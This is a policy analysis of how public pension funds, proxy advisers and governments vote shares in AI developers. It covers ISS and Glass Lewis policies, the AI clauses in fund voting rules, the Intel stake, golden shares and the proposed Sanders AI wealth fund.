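Agreement on these subjects may not extend to catastrophic risks. The National Legal and Policy Center has also campaigned against what it calls "woke bias" in Google's Gemini, and some investors who want less biased models may not care whether a model could escape human control. AI safety is already a partisan issue in Washington. According to Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026), Anthropic warned investors that it could be "disproportionately or selectively targeted" because of its positions on AI safety, which Axios read as a reference to the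 Trump administration.

No state treasurer or attorney general appears to have attacked a public fund for pressing an AI company on safety. That is only mildly reassuring, because few funds have pressed one. The best-known official to do so, New York City's comptroller, is a Democrat, and he asked for a delay. A request for a delay is the most likely to provoke a reaction like the one in Texas, because it could threaten data-centre construction that governors want. A request for outside testing is much less threatening, and a fund could make it harder to portray as partisan by filing the proposal jointly with a conservative group.

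## ISS, Glass Lewis and the votes of public funds

Public funds buy help from proxy advisers because they have so many votes to cast. Florida's State Board of Administration votes at more than 12,000 shareholder meetings a year and makes more than 110,000 decisions, according to its *2024 Annual Corporate Governance Summary* (2025). At fifteen minutes each, those decisions would take about 15 people a full year, and most American companies hold their meetings in the same few weeks of spring. CalPERS reports voting in 34,057 director elections, only about a quarter of them in the United States. Small funds with one or two people to handle voting need the help most.

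### What a proxy adviser sells

The two main advisers are ISS and Glass Lewis. Glass Lewis covers more than 30,000 meetings a year for clients who together manage over $40 trillion, according to its *2026 Benchmark Policy Guidelines*. A client receives a research report weeks before the deadline, with a recommendation on every item, and software that casts the votes and keeps the records.

An adviser's recommendation depends on which policy the client has chosen. Each adviser has a standard policy. Glass Lewis calls its version the benchmark and says it reflects broad investor opinion. A client can instead write its own policy and pay the adviser to apply it. The advisers also sell ready-made alternatives, such as the one in ISS's *2025 Public Fund Proxy Voting Guidelines Updates*.

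Two ISS clients can get opposite advice on the same AI proposal if they use different voting policies. ISS's *Sustainability US Policy Updates* adds an AI section to one optional policy for 2026. Under that section, ISS generally supports proposals for AI reports or policies in line with internationally accepted frameworks. The section lists child safety, surveillance, misinformation, weapons and energy use among the risks. It does not mention people losing control of an AI system, though its scope includes "safety and security issues".

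For 2026, ISS's standard policy no longer generally supports several common kinds of shareholder proposal, including requests for reports on climate risk and human rights. ISS now judges them case by case. The law firm Cooley suggests in *ISS Governance Announces US 2026 Benchmark Policy Updates* (2025) that ISS was probably responding to complaints from industry groups and politicians.

Funds also differ in how much of their voting they delegate. San Francisco's pension system, SFERS, has its own staff vote, with support from a research provider (SFERS's *ESG Policy*, 2024). Vermont delegates voting to its investment managers and voting agents, who must follow its written guidelines. The board of SCERS, the pension system of Sacramento County, California, authorises an outside service to vote its shares (SCERS's *Proxy Voting Policy*).

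ISS also consults for the companies whose ballots it analyses, which worries its critics. ISS says the consulting is separate and that its published guidelines keep its recommendations objective. *Beyond Bias* (2026) tests this by having an AI model apply the guidelines to shareholder proposals and recommend a vote for or against each. If ISS's actual recommendation differs from the model's, outside influence is one possible reason, but the model may also have misread a vague guideline.

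### How many votes a recommendation moves

Shareholders vote very differently on items that ISS supports and those it opposes. Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) gives average support in the first half of 2026 at companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares.

| Item | Support when ISS was in favour | Support when ISS was against | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental proposals | 33% | 14% | 19 |
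| Social proposals | 34% | 10% | 24 |
| Governance proposals | 41% | 17% | 24 |
| Proposals from opponents of ESG | 24% | 3% | 21 |
| Executive pay | 94.4% | 73.5% | 20.9 |

As Cooley points out, these gaps are correlations. ISS and the shareholders read the same proposals, and both tend to prefer the better ones. Suppose investors with 5 percent of the votes follow ISS, and the other investors, voting on the merits, cast 30 percent of their votes for a good proposal and 10 percent for a bad one. If ISS backs only the good proposal, that proposal gets 33.5 percent of all votes and the bad one gets 9.5 percent. The gap is 24 points, the same as for social proposals in the table, but ISS's advice changed support for each proposal by only 5 points.

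*The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms* (2016), by Nadya Malenko and Yao Shen, estimates the effect of ISS's advice on shareholder votes about executive pay. ISS looked harder at pay when a company's one-year and three-year shareholder returns were both below the median for its industry. It was therefore more likely to oppose pay at companies just below that cutoff than at similar companies just above it. By comparing the two groups, Malenko and Shen estimated that in 2010 and 2011 a negative recommendation cut support for a company's pay by 25 percentage points.

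That effect is very large, about the size of the raw gap on pay today. But it applies to companies near the cutoff, at a time when most American shareholders were voting on pay for the first time. In *The Power of Proxy Advisors* (2010), Stephen Choi, Jill Fisch and Marcel Kahan studied director elections and accounted for other facts about the companies and directors that investors care about. They found that an ISS recommendation shifted 6 to 10 percent of the votes, much less than the raw gap suggested.

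No comparable estimate appears to exist for AI proposals. If a recommendation moved 10 percent of independent votes, it would change the result by nearly 10 points at Microsoft but by only about 3 at Meta, where independent shareholders cast 31 percent of the votes in 2026. A researcher could better estimate the effect by comparing the advisers' recommendations, which clients pay for, with the votes of funds such as Florida's and Norway's, which publish their decisions days before each meeting.

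*Staying Alive* (Carter and Carlock 2026) concludes that ISS's influence has not waned. At S&P 500 companies, the gap in support between social proposals that ISS backed and those it didn't grew from 18 points in 2025 to 24 in 2026. But ISS backed only 13 percent of social proposals in 2026, down from 46 percent in 2024, and an adviser that supports only the strongest proposals will show a wide gap even if investors follow its advice no more than before. The 30-point gap on environmental proposals in 2026 depends on just two proposals that ISS supported.

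ISS's support for social proposals fell by 31 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, which could still have reduced votes for AI proposals. If each favorable ISS recommendation adds 10 points to a proposal's support, this change would lower average support by about 3 points, and by less at companies with a controlling founder. Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell by 11.6 points over the same period, so most of the fall must have had other causes.

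### Where San Francisco's AI policy came from

An adviser can also influence a fund by supplying the wording of its policy. In November 2024, Glass Lewis published its standard policy for 2025 with a new AI clause, and the trustees of San Francisco's pension fund, SFERS, approved theirs in February 2025. The table compares the current clauses from Glass Lewis and SFERS's *Proxy Voting Guidelines* (2026) with the clause in the Vermont Pension Investment Commission's *Global Proxy Voting Policy* (2025).

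| Subject | Glass Lewis | SFERS | Vermont Pension Investment Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board's task | "take steps to mitigate exposure to" material risks | "take steps to mitigate exposure to" material risks | "actively engaged" in AI oversight |
| Internal rules | Companies "should consider adopting strong internal frameworks" | Companies should "adopt strong internal frameworks" | Companies should "govern the use of artificial intelligence responsibly" |
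| Directors' knowledge | "fully versed on this rapidly evolving and dynamic issue" | "fully versed on this rapidly evolving and dynamic issue" | "kept informed" about AI technologies |
| Before an incident | "generally not make voting recommendations" | "generally not make voting decisions" | No equivalent sentence |
| What prompts a vote | "material harm to shareholders" | "material harm to shareholders" | Shareholders "materially impacted" |
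| Possible response | "may recommend against appropriate directors" | "may vote against appropriate directors" | Case-by-case review of directors |

San Francisco adopted Glass Lewis's text, but it expects companies to have internal frameworks, while Glass Lewis asks them to consider having them. It also left out the suggestion that boards might appoint directors with AI expertise. Vermont wrote most of its clause itself and added bias, fairness and regular updates after an incident, but its condition for a vote is much the same.

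Borrowing the text was a reasonable choice for a $33 billion fund that cannot employ a specialist in every subject on the ballot. But it means a few people at Glass Lewis largely decided when San Francisco would hold directors responsible for AI. Anyone who wanted public funds to act earlier could therefore have achieved more by persuading Glass Lewis to change one paragraph than by lobbying a single pension board.

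### What happens if a fund waits for harm

Glass Lewis has the same rule for cyberattacks. It generally takes no position on a board's oversight until a serious attack has occurred. Attacks are common enough that a board's record is some evidence of how careful it has been.

Shareholders have no such record for rare, severe accidents. Suppose an AI developer's board accepts a 2 percent annual chance of catastrophe. The chance of ten years without one is about 82 percent. For a board that accepts a 4 percent annual chance, it is still about 66 percent. Under San Francisco's rule, the more careless board would probably get through the decade without a protest vote over AI.

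On some subjects, San Francisco votes against directors without waiting for harm to occur. It opposes the chair of the governance committee at any Russell 3000 company that fails to disclose clearly how its board oversees environmental or social issues. The fund could apply the same rule to AI by opposing the responsible director at any developer that does not disclose who can stop a release.

Responsible Investor's *US pension funds to target directors over AI oversight failings* reports that Florida's $257 billion fund may vote against directors when a board has failed to set risk guidelines, review management's proposals and acquire expertise. Florida also said it would support "reasonable" proposals for AI disclosure. Majority Action reported in February 2026 that none of the 25 largest American public pension funds mentioned AI in its voting policy, but it missed Florida's policy.

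CalPERS followed in April 2026. It may now withhold votes from directors where there is evidence of "failed and/or insufficient oversight of AI-related risks" (Ervine, 2026, *Voting Guidelines*). CalPERS could apply this clause to a director who approved the release of a model that had failed its safety tests, even if nothing had gone wrong yet. But boards cannot tell from the clause what oversight CalPERS would consider sufficient.

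Railpen, the British railway pension scheme, considers harm to society as well as to shareholders, and its policy lists discrimination, misinformation, privacy violations, emissions and job losses. It could therefore oppose a director over damage to a hospital network even if the developer's share price didn't fall. Like San Francisco, it could do so only after the damage had happened.

Funds' voting policies are often more specific about shareholder rights than about AI. San Francisco's fund may oppose a company's lead independent director or its whole board for leaving a shareholder proposal off the ballot without the SEC's explicit agreement. SEC staff stopped giving opinions on most exclusions, so nearly every exclusion in 2026, including Amazon's, lacked that agreement. CalPERS adopted a similar rule in April and may campaign against the directors involved. As long as Rule 14a-8 remains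 in force, these voting rules may do more for AI safety than the funds' AI clauses, because they give boards a reason to let proposals reach a vote.

San Francisco also generally opposes directors within a year of a company going public if the company has unequal voting rights that do not expire within about seven years. The founders' special share at Anthropic has no such expiry date. The fund's policy therefore points to a vote against the directors on Anthropic's first ballot, regardless of how the company handles safety.

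### Political pressure on the advisers

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the SEC, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Labor Department to increase oversight of proxy advisers and curb their influence, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *Glass Lewis Publishes 2026 Benchmark Proxy Voting Policy Guidelines*. The FTC had opened an antitrust investigation of ISS and Glass Lewis the month before, and several Republican state attorneys general were also pursuing the two firms.

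The order does not regulate how a public pension fund votes, but it could affect a small fund by making advice more cautious or more expensive. Carter and Carlock attribute part of the decline in ISS's support for environmental and social proposals to this pressure. The order cannot explain most of the decline, because ISS's support for social proposals had already dropped to 15 percent at meetings in early 2025.

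Texas passed its own law in 2025, Senate Bill 2337. It covers advice about companies with their headquarters or legal home in Texas, including SpaceX, which owns xAI. An adviser that considers environmental, social or governance factors must state prominently that it is not advising solely in shareholders' financial interest. ISS and Glass Lewis sued, arguing that the state was forcing them to condemn their own work. In August 2025 Judge Alan Albright, who later struck down the Texas blacklist law, blocked the state from enforcing the new law against them while the case continued.

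The Texas notice would be awkward for a small fund. If its adviser recommended a vote for outside testing at SpaceX because an accident could bring lawsuits, and Texas treated that reason as a social factor, the trustees would have on file a written notice that the advice they followed was not purely financial. Someone suing them for disloyalty would quote it, so they would need their own financial analysis even though they had already paid the adviser for one.

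### Four recommendations in place of one

Glass Lewis plans to stop offering its standard policy after the 2026 season. According to Paul, Weiss' *Glass Lewis Releases 2026 Benchmark Policy Guidelines*, from 2027 it will issue four recommendations on each company's ballot, one each for active owners, investors who generally side with management, those focused on governance and those focused on sustainability. Majority Action reports that Glass Lewis also intends to use AI to help clients develop their own policies.

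Small funds will lose a convenient default in 2027, when their trustees will have to choose a point of view. Trustees who followed the standard recommendation could tell critics on both sides that they were taking ordinary professional advice. An AI proposal could easily be recommended under the sustainability option but not under the management one, and a governor or a union can then ask the trustees why they chose one over the other. The choice does make a fund's position clearer to its members, who may not have known that the fund had a position.

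San Francisco keeps its AI clause because the text is now in its own guidelines. But AI changes every few months, and the trustees will no longer have a standard Glass Lewis policy to copy when it does.

### When an AI system casts the vote

In January 2026 JPMorgan and Wells Fargo said they would stop using proxy advisers and use internal AI systems for voting decisions instead. The same month, Brian Daly, who directs the SEC's investment management division, suggested that asset managers could use AI agents to produce recommendations and cast votes. If a public fund leaves voting to an asset manager that does this, software may determine the fund's votes on AI safety.

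AI could help small funds the most. Majority Action notes that it could let funds that have relied on an adviser's template apply their own policy across thousands of meetings. It also warns that AI may invent facts, carry hidden bias and make it unclear who is accountable for a vote. Systems trained mainly on past votes and conventional financial measures may also handle market-wide risks badly. The largest American managers opposed nearly every shareholder proposal on AI, so a system trained on their votes would probably do the same.

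Fortune's *When AI decides how shareholders vote, boards need to rethink governance* (2026) argues that AI voting systems shift human judgment to choosing the training data, weighting each factor and setting the rules for overriding the result. Outsiders can read a proxy adviser's voting policy, but they rarely see these choices. A fund should ask its manager to disclose them and to name the person who can change a vote.

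If a fund used Google's model to decide how to vote on a proposal that Alphabet opposes, it would also face a conflict of interest that no proxy adviser has had. The model might favour Alphabet even if Google never meant it to, and the fund could not easily rule this out. The fund could put each AI proposal to models from two developers and have a member of staff decide whenever the models disagree.

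Before relying on any system, a fund should test it on ballots its staff have already decided, and measure its accuracy on AI proposals separately. If 500 test votes include ten on AI, a system could agree with the staff 98 percent of the time and still get all ten wrong.

The wording of the policy matters more when software applies it. Neither a person nor a model can apply a standard like "insufficient oversight" consistently without further guidance. A fund of any size could instead adopt a rule to support any request that a developer publish the results of outside tests before a major release, unless the developer already does so.

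## The United States government in Intel, and the state as shareholder

In August 2025 the United States government took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel and promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters. A pension fund would give up most of its influence by making such a promise, but a national government gives up less because it can also tax, subsidise, license and sue a company. In 2026 Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and OpenAI each raised the idea of public ownership in the companies that build AI models, so the rules for voting a state's shares could soon matter for AI safety.

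### How the government got its shares

Intel was the largest beneficiary of the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) describes an agreement under which the government would pay the company $8.87 billion. About $5.7 billion was an existing grant paid early, and $3.2 billion came from a programme to make secure chips for defence. In return, Intel issued 433.3 million shares to the Commerce Department at an average of $20.47 each. Some of the shares stay in escrow until the government pays the defence money.

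Intel had already won these grants, and its board did not seek a new shareholder. On 7 August Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China, and the two men met four days later. A Commerce Department lawyer then warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", according to court documents cited in *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026). The board called the proposed terms unattractive in its minutes, but approved the deal two days later.

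Richard Paisner, a shareholder, has sued to cancel the government's Intel shares. He argues in *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026) that no law authorises the government to acquire Intel stock, and that the board gave in to extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the directors negotiated and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. The Commerce Department moved the case from a Delaware court to a federal one in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). A judge will hear it on 10 December.

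The government has made money on Intel so far. Its shares were worth about $61 billion at their peak in June 2026 and about $24 billion in early November, according to Phillips's *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (2026). It lost about $10 billion on its rescue of General Motors in the financial crisis, when it put in nearly $50 billion for roughly 60 percent of the company, according to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025). Neither result is strong evidence about the state's skill as an owner, because chip shares generally rose and fell sharply in 2026 and General Motors was close to bankruptcy when the government bought in.

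### The promise to vote with the board

The Commerce Department must vote for every director and proposal that Intel's board recommends, and against everything else. It may vote freely in three cases: if Intel would break the agreement, if a vote would seriously damage the company's relationship with the government, or if a vote would stop Intel from meeting its obligations under the deal. It also does not have to cast a vote that breaks the law. The second exception might cover a proposal to stop selling chips to the military, but it probably would not cover a proposal for a safety audit, so the government would have to oppose the audit if the board did.

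Intel's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026) lists the government as the largest shareholder, with 8.4 percent, just ahead of Vanguard. At the annual meeting in May 2026, shareholders elected all eleven directors and rejected three shareholder proposals. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2026) reports 319 million votes for a proposed report on human rights checks and 2,884 million against, or 10 percent support. If the government voted all its shares against, as the agreement required, support among the other shareholders was 11.5 percent. The government's votes did not decide any item on the ballot.

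The government's shares could decide a closer vote. They equal about 13.5 percent of the votes for and against that proposal, so at the same turnout a proposal the board opposed would need 58 percent of the other votes to reach half of the total. If the shares still in escrow carried no votes, it would need 55 percent.

Paisner complains that the board "grabbed the voting power for itself" when it could have issued shares without votes. That objection is sound whatever the court decides about the rest of his case. Intel warned investors that the arrangement would reduce their influence over the choice of directors.

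### Subsidies, permits and contracts

The stake gives the government no board seat and no special right to information, according to Intel's announcement on Business Wire. But the government already had enough influence over Intel to obtain the stake. It could withhold grants, and its lawyer told Intel to consider how useful the administration's support might be with customers.

TechRepublic's *US Government Secures 10% Stake in Intel in an Unprecedented Deal* notes that Nvidia and AMD must pay the government a percentage of their AI chip sales in China. The government didn't need shareholder votes at either company to obtain these payments, because neither can export restricted chips without government permission.

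The Intel deal reduced the government's influence in one respect. Under the original grant, Intel received money as it reached milestones in building its factories, and the Commerce Department could withhold money if a project fell behind. The new agreement cancelled most of those obligations as far as the law allowed. The department gave up enforceable conditions and received shares that it mostly can't vote as it likes. A September 2025 letter to the commerce secretary, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), objected that the money came "with no meaningful strings attached".

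The agreement does contain one strong condition, which discourages Intel's board from selling the foundry, the business that makes chips for other companies, but does not forbid it. If Intel stops owning at least 51 percent of the foundry, the government may buy another 240.5 million Intel shares at $20 each. At Intel's early November price of $56.28, that right would be worth about $8.7 billion, and the other shareholders would bear the cost.

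A government could use the same device for AI safety. It might lend a developer money for data centres and receive the right to buy shares cheaply only if the company released a major model without an outside test. The company would know in advance the penalty for skipping the test, and the government would not have to win a shareholder vote. The government could also refuse to buy any model that outsiders had not tested, which requires no shares.

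### What 1 percent buys in China

The Chinese state has gained formal power inside technology companies by buying very small stakes, known as special management shares or "golden shares". In 2020 a state-backed investor paid about 10.7 million yuan, then roughly $1.5 million, for 1 percent of a Beijing subsidiary of Weibo, the social media company. According to Weibo's annual reports to American investors, the investor may appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors, who can veto certain decisions about content and future fundraising. In 2021 another state-backed investor bought 1 percent of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and also received one of three board seats. ByteDance says this arrangement concerns only its Chinese services.

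The state's power comes from the terms attached to its shares. One percent of the votes would change almost nothing at a shareholder meeting, but a director with a veto learns of decisions early and can block them. The state also bought into the subsidiaries that hold the licences to operate in China. A pension fund with listed Weibo shares owns part of the parent company, so it has no direct vote on who joins the subsidiary's board.

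The United States used a similar device when Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025. The government received one special share, which requires the president's consent before the company moves its headquarters abroad or closes certain plants.

A golden share could give a safety agency the power to block the release of an AI model that had failed a specified test. An advisory vote cannot give any American public fund that power. But a veto over "unsafe" models could easily become a veto over models that criticise the government, much like the control over content in China. A law creating such a share would need to name the tests, require the agency to publish its reasons and let the company appeal to a court.

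### Proposals for a public fund of AI shares

In June 2026 Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (Tech Times, 2026) describes a proposal for OpenAI to donate shares to a public wealth fund, with Anthropic "sitting it out". In July Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was reportedly suggesting that each leading company give 5 percent of its equity (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026). OpenAI was in early talks about such a deal, according to *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (The Irish Times, 2026). A 5 percent stake in OpenAI would bring in money for the public but give it little control, because the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors.

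The American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, proposed by Senator Sanders, an independent from Vermont, would impose a one-time tax of 50 percent on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million in yearly receipts from AI, including data centres and robotics as well as models, according to Leddy in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. A company like Alphabet would have 90 days to separate its AI business from its other businesses, so that the public received half of the AI business.

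A seven-member commission would vote the shares. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. According to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, the commission would use its votes to block decisions that hurt Americans and push for policies that help them. Sanders wants the public to be able to "slow it down". Fortune (2026) reported that the plan, as he first described it, also included seats on the companies' boards.

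Half of the votes would usually give the fund control. If it voted all its shares and the other investors voted 80 percent of theirs, the fund would cast 56 percent of the votes cast. Founders' special shares could prevent the fund from gaining control. At Anthropic, half of the ordinary shares would carry only about a quarter of the general vote unless the law overrode the founders' rights.

Pension funds that already own AI shares would pay for part of the new fund, because an investor with 1 percent of a company would end up with half a percent. Most American pension fund members would get something back as citizens, since Sanders proposes to pay out 5 percent of the fund each year, or just over $1,000 a person. Norwegians, whose wealth fund is among the largest owners of these companies, would not receive these payments.

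Sanders's office values the fund at $7 trillion and says that the companies, not the government, would bear any losses. The government would have spent nothing on the shares, but the payments would still depend on their value. If the shares fell by 60 percent, as Intel's did between June and November, a $1,000 payment would drop to $400.

According to Roll Call (2026), the bill is unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress, but the general idea has support in both parties and in the industry. Tom's Hardware reports that Vice President JD Vance has said Trump supports giving Americans a stake in AI companies.

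*AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* (Tilo, 2026) reported in July that 69 percent of 1,690 American adults polled by the research firm Verasight supported transferring half of the companies' stock to a public fund. Support was 64 percent when the question mentioned Sanders. Respondents may just have liked the prospect of a yearly payment, so the poll is weak evidence that they want officials to run the companies. Only 30 percent said they trusted the government more than leading developers to judge whether a model is safe.

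### What politics does to a fund and its companies

In *Public Pension Fund Activism in Corporate Governance Reconsidered* (1993), the classic warning about politically controlled shareholders, Yale law professor Roberta Romano argued that officials press public funds to support local jobs and popular causes, and that this pressure weakens the case for giving the funds more power over companies. She found that state pension funds earned higher returns in the second half of the 1980s when members elected more of the trustees. Her sample covered only about fifty funds and a few years, and well-run states may choose both better boards and better investments.

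Aleksandar Andonov, Yael Hochberg and Joshua Rauh (2018) had much more data than earlier researchers. Their paper, *Political Representation and Governance*, studied thousands of private equity investments by about 200 American public pension funds between 1990 and 2011. Funds with more state officials on their boards earned less, even though those officials had relatively strong financial education and experience. The gap was wider where officials had received more political donations from the finance industry. Contrary to Romano's result, boards dominated by member-elected trustees also did poorly, although less so. Their poor results were apparently due to those trustees knowing less about finance.

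Hochberg and Rauh found one likely reason in *Local Overweighting and Underperformance* (2013). Public pension funds put too much of their private equity money into their home states, and those investments returned 2 to 4 percentage points a year less than similar ones elsewhere.

These studies concern how funds choose investments, and a fund that owns the whole index has fewer chances to favour a governor's friends. A state fund that received shares under the Sanders bill would not choose its companies at all, but it could still use its votes to do political favours, for example by pressing a developer to build a data centre in a senator's state.

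The effect on the companies themselves is more relevant to the question about AI. *The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount* (2015), by Bernardo Bortolotti, Veljko Fotak and William Megginson, compared about 1,000 purchases of listed shares by sovereign wealth funds with about 6,000 by private financial investors between 1980 and 2012. When investors learned of a purchase, the company's share price rose, beyond what the market would explain, by an average of a little over 2 percent for sovereign funds and about 5 percent for private investors. Over the next three years, companies with a sovereign investor were also less profitable and had slower sales growth than the comparison companies.

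The discount was larger when the fund took a board seat and when a fund under strict government control bought a bigger stake, which suggests that investors feared political interference. The discount may also reflect differences in the companies that sovereign funds chose, which statistical controls can't fully remove. Share prices still rose on average after a sovereign fund invested, so investors apparently thought state money was useful but worth less than private money.

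A state owner might be right to make a developer delay a dangerous model, even though the delay would reduce the developer's profits and value. The study did not examine whether public benefits made up for lower profits. Its findings are still a reason to make a state fund explain what the public receives for any value the fund gives up.

### Four ways to vote a 30 percent stake

Suppose a state fund owns 30 percent of an AI developer. A shareholder proposes a safety audit, the board opposes it, and the other shareholders vote 60 to 40 in favour. Their support amounts to 42 percent of all votes (60 percent of 70). The audit therefore fails if the fund votes with the board, as the government must at Intel, but passes with 72 percent if the fund votes in favour.

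The fund could also mirror the other holders by casting 60 percent of its votes for the audit and 40 percent against, which would leave overall support at 60 percent. The result would be the same if the fund's shares carried no votes. The last column below shows the results if the other holders oppose the audit by 60 to 40.

| How the fund votes | Support if 60% of the others are in favour | Support if 40% of the others are in favour |
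|---|---|---|
| With the board | 42% | 28% |
| Mirrors the other holders | 60% | 40% |
| Has no votes | 60% | 40% |
| In favour | 72% | 58% |

A government with a 30 percent stake that votes with the board can defeat an audit that most other investors want, because they would need 71 percent support among themselves to pass it. If the government votes in favour, it can pass an audit that most of them reject. A different government could use the same stake to remove safety rules.

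Mirroring avoids both outcomes and has an American precedent. After the 2009 bank rescue, the Treasury owned about a third of Citigroup. It agreed to vote its shares on most matters in the same proportions as the other shareholders voted theirs, but could vote as it chose on a few, including directors and mergers.

Mirroring still increases the power of the other large holders. An asset manager with 7 percent of the shares would in effect control 10 percent of the vote, and the largest American managers have opposed nearly every AI proposal. At a company with a dominant founder, the fund would need to mirror only the outside shareholders to avoid copying the founder's votes.

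Non-voting shares are simpler, and a later government can't start voting with them. But if a board ignores a serious danger, the state can act only through a separate contract or law.

### Passing the votes to citizens

A fund could let citizens decide how its shares are voted. Large asset managers already let some investors choose among voting policies, but only 2 percent of eligible investors joined Vanguard's pilot, according to *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025). With so few taking part, the result depends on what happens to everyone else's shares.

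Suppose 2 percent of citizens vote on the audit and 80 percent of those vote in favour, while the other holders are again 60 percent in favour. If the unused shares follow the board's recommendation, the audit fails with 42.5 percent support. If nobody votes the unused shares, it passes with 60 percent. If the unused shares are split in the same proportion as the citizens' votes, it passes with 66 percent. The officials who write the default rule therefore have more influence than the citizens who vote.

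Fulay and colleagues propose a way to deal with low participation. Each investor would answer questions or give an interview about their views, and a language model would estimate how likely that person is to support each proposal. The fund would average these estimates, weighted by the size of each person's investment. A national fund could instead weight every citizen equally. If the estimates for three citizens were 90, 60 and 15 percent, their average support would be 55 percent.

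The fund would also have to decide how to turn that average into votes. Suppose estimated national support for the audit is 55 percent, but holders of only 40 percent of the other shares favour it. If the fund splits its 30 percent stake in proportion to national support, total support is 44.5 percent and the audit fails. If it votes the whole stake with the national majority, total support is 58 percent and the audit passes. Fulay and colleagues leave both options open.

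They want such a system eventually to predict how people would vote if they had time to study an issue. That could help with AI safety, which few people can follow closely, but nobody can directly check a prediction of what a person would think after weeks of study. Language models can also be less accurate about minority groups, although detailed interviews seem to reduce the problem. Averaging millions of estimates does not remove an error that they share. If the model overstated everyone's support by 6 points, the fund could cast its whole stake for a proposal that 51 percent of citizens opposed. The model might also come from the same AI company whose shareholders are voting.

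An investor assembly would avoid that conflict. Luigi Zingales and colleagues propose that about 150 randomly chosen investors hear from experts, debate, and write guidelines for the fund's manager. It would cost more, and those who agree to attend may differ from those who refuse. But a few days of discussion are probably more useful than a million quick answers on a subject as technical as model testing. The assembly could set the fund's policy once a year, and staff could apply it to each ballot.

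### When the regulator owns shares

The Commerce Department owns the Intel stake, controls exports of advanced chips and houses the federal centre that tests AI models. Its decisions on whether Intel's rivals may sell chips abroad can affect the value of its own shares. Leddy reports that Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues the government cannot stay neutral towards AI companies it partly owns, because it also buys from, taxes and investigates them.

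The government already has a financial interest in every profitable company because it collects 21 percent of profits in federal corporate tax. If it also owned half of a company, its share of each extra dollar of profit would rise from 21 cents to about 60. A safety rule that cut the value of AI companies by 2 percent would cost a $7 trillion fund $140 billion. The fund's yearly payment would fall by only about $20 a person, but opponents would certainly cite the loss as a reason to reject the rule.

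A separate body could hold the shares. It would have no role in regulation and would be legally barred from lobbying the regulators. In Norway, the finance ministry sets the rules for the country's wealth fund and leaves the voting to the central bank. This division protects individual votes better than it protects the rules, which parliament changed in a day when the fund's technology holdings seemed at risk.

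A passive state that entrenches the board is the more predictable of the two dangers, because a promise like the one at Intel weakens other shareholders at every contested vote. Political control would do more damage, since a government with half of the votes could replace the directors. The best compromise is probably for the fund to mirror the votes of other outside shareholders on most items and vote freely on a short, published list of issues, such as outside testing and accident reporting. The fund should announce its reasons before each meeting so that other investors can see whether it is acting on safety or something else.

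Legislation is a better way to stop a dangerous release than shareholding. Congress could give the federal government the power to block risky AI systems without buying shares, and that power would also cover companies in which the public had no stake. In the Verasight poll, 81 percent of respondents wanted the government to have this power, more than wanted it to own the shares.
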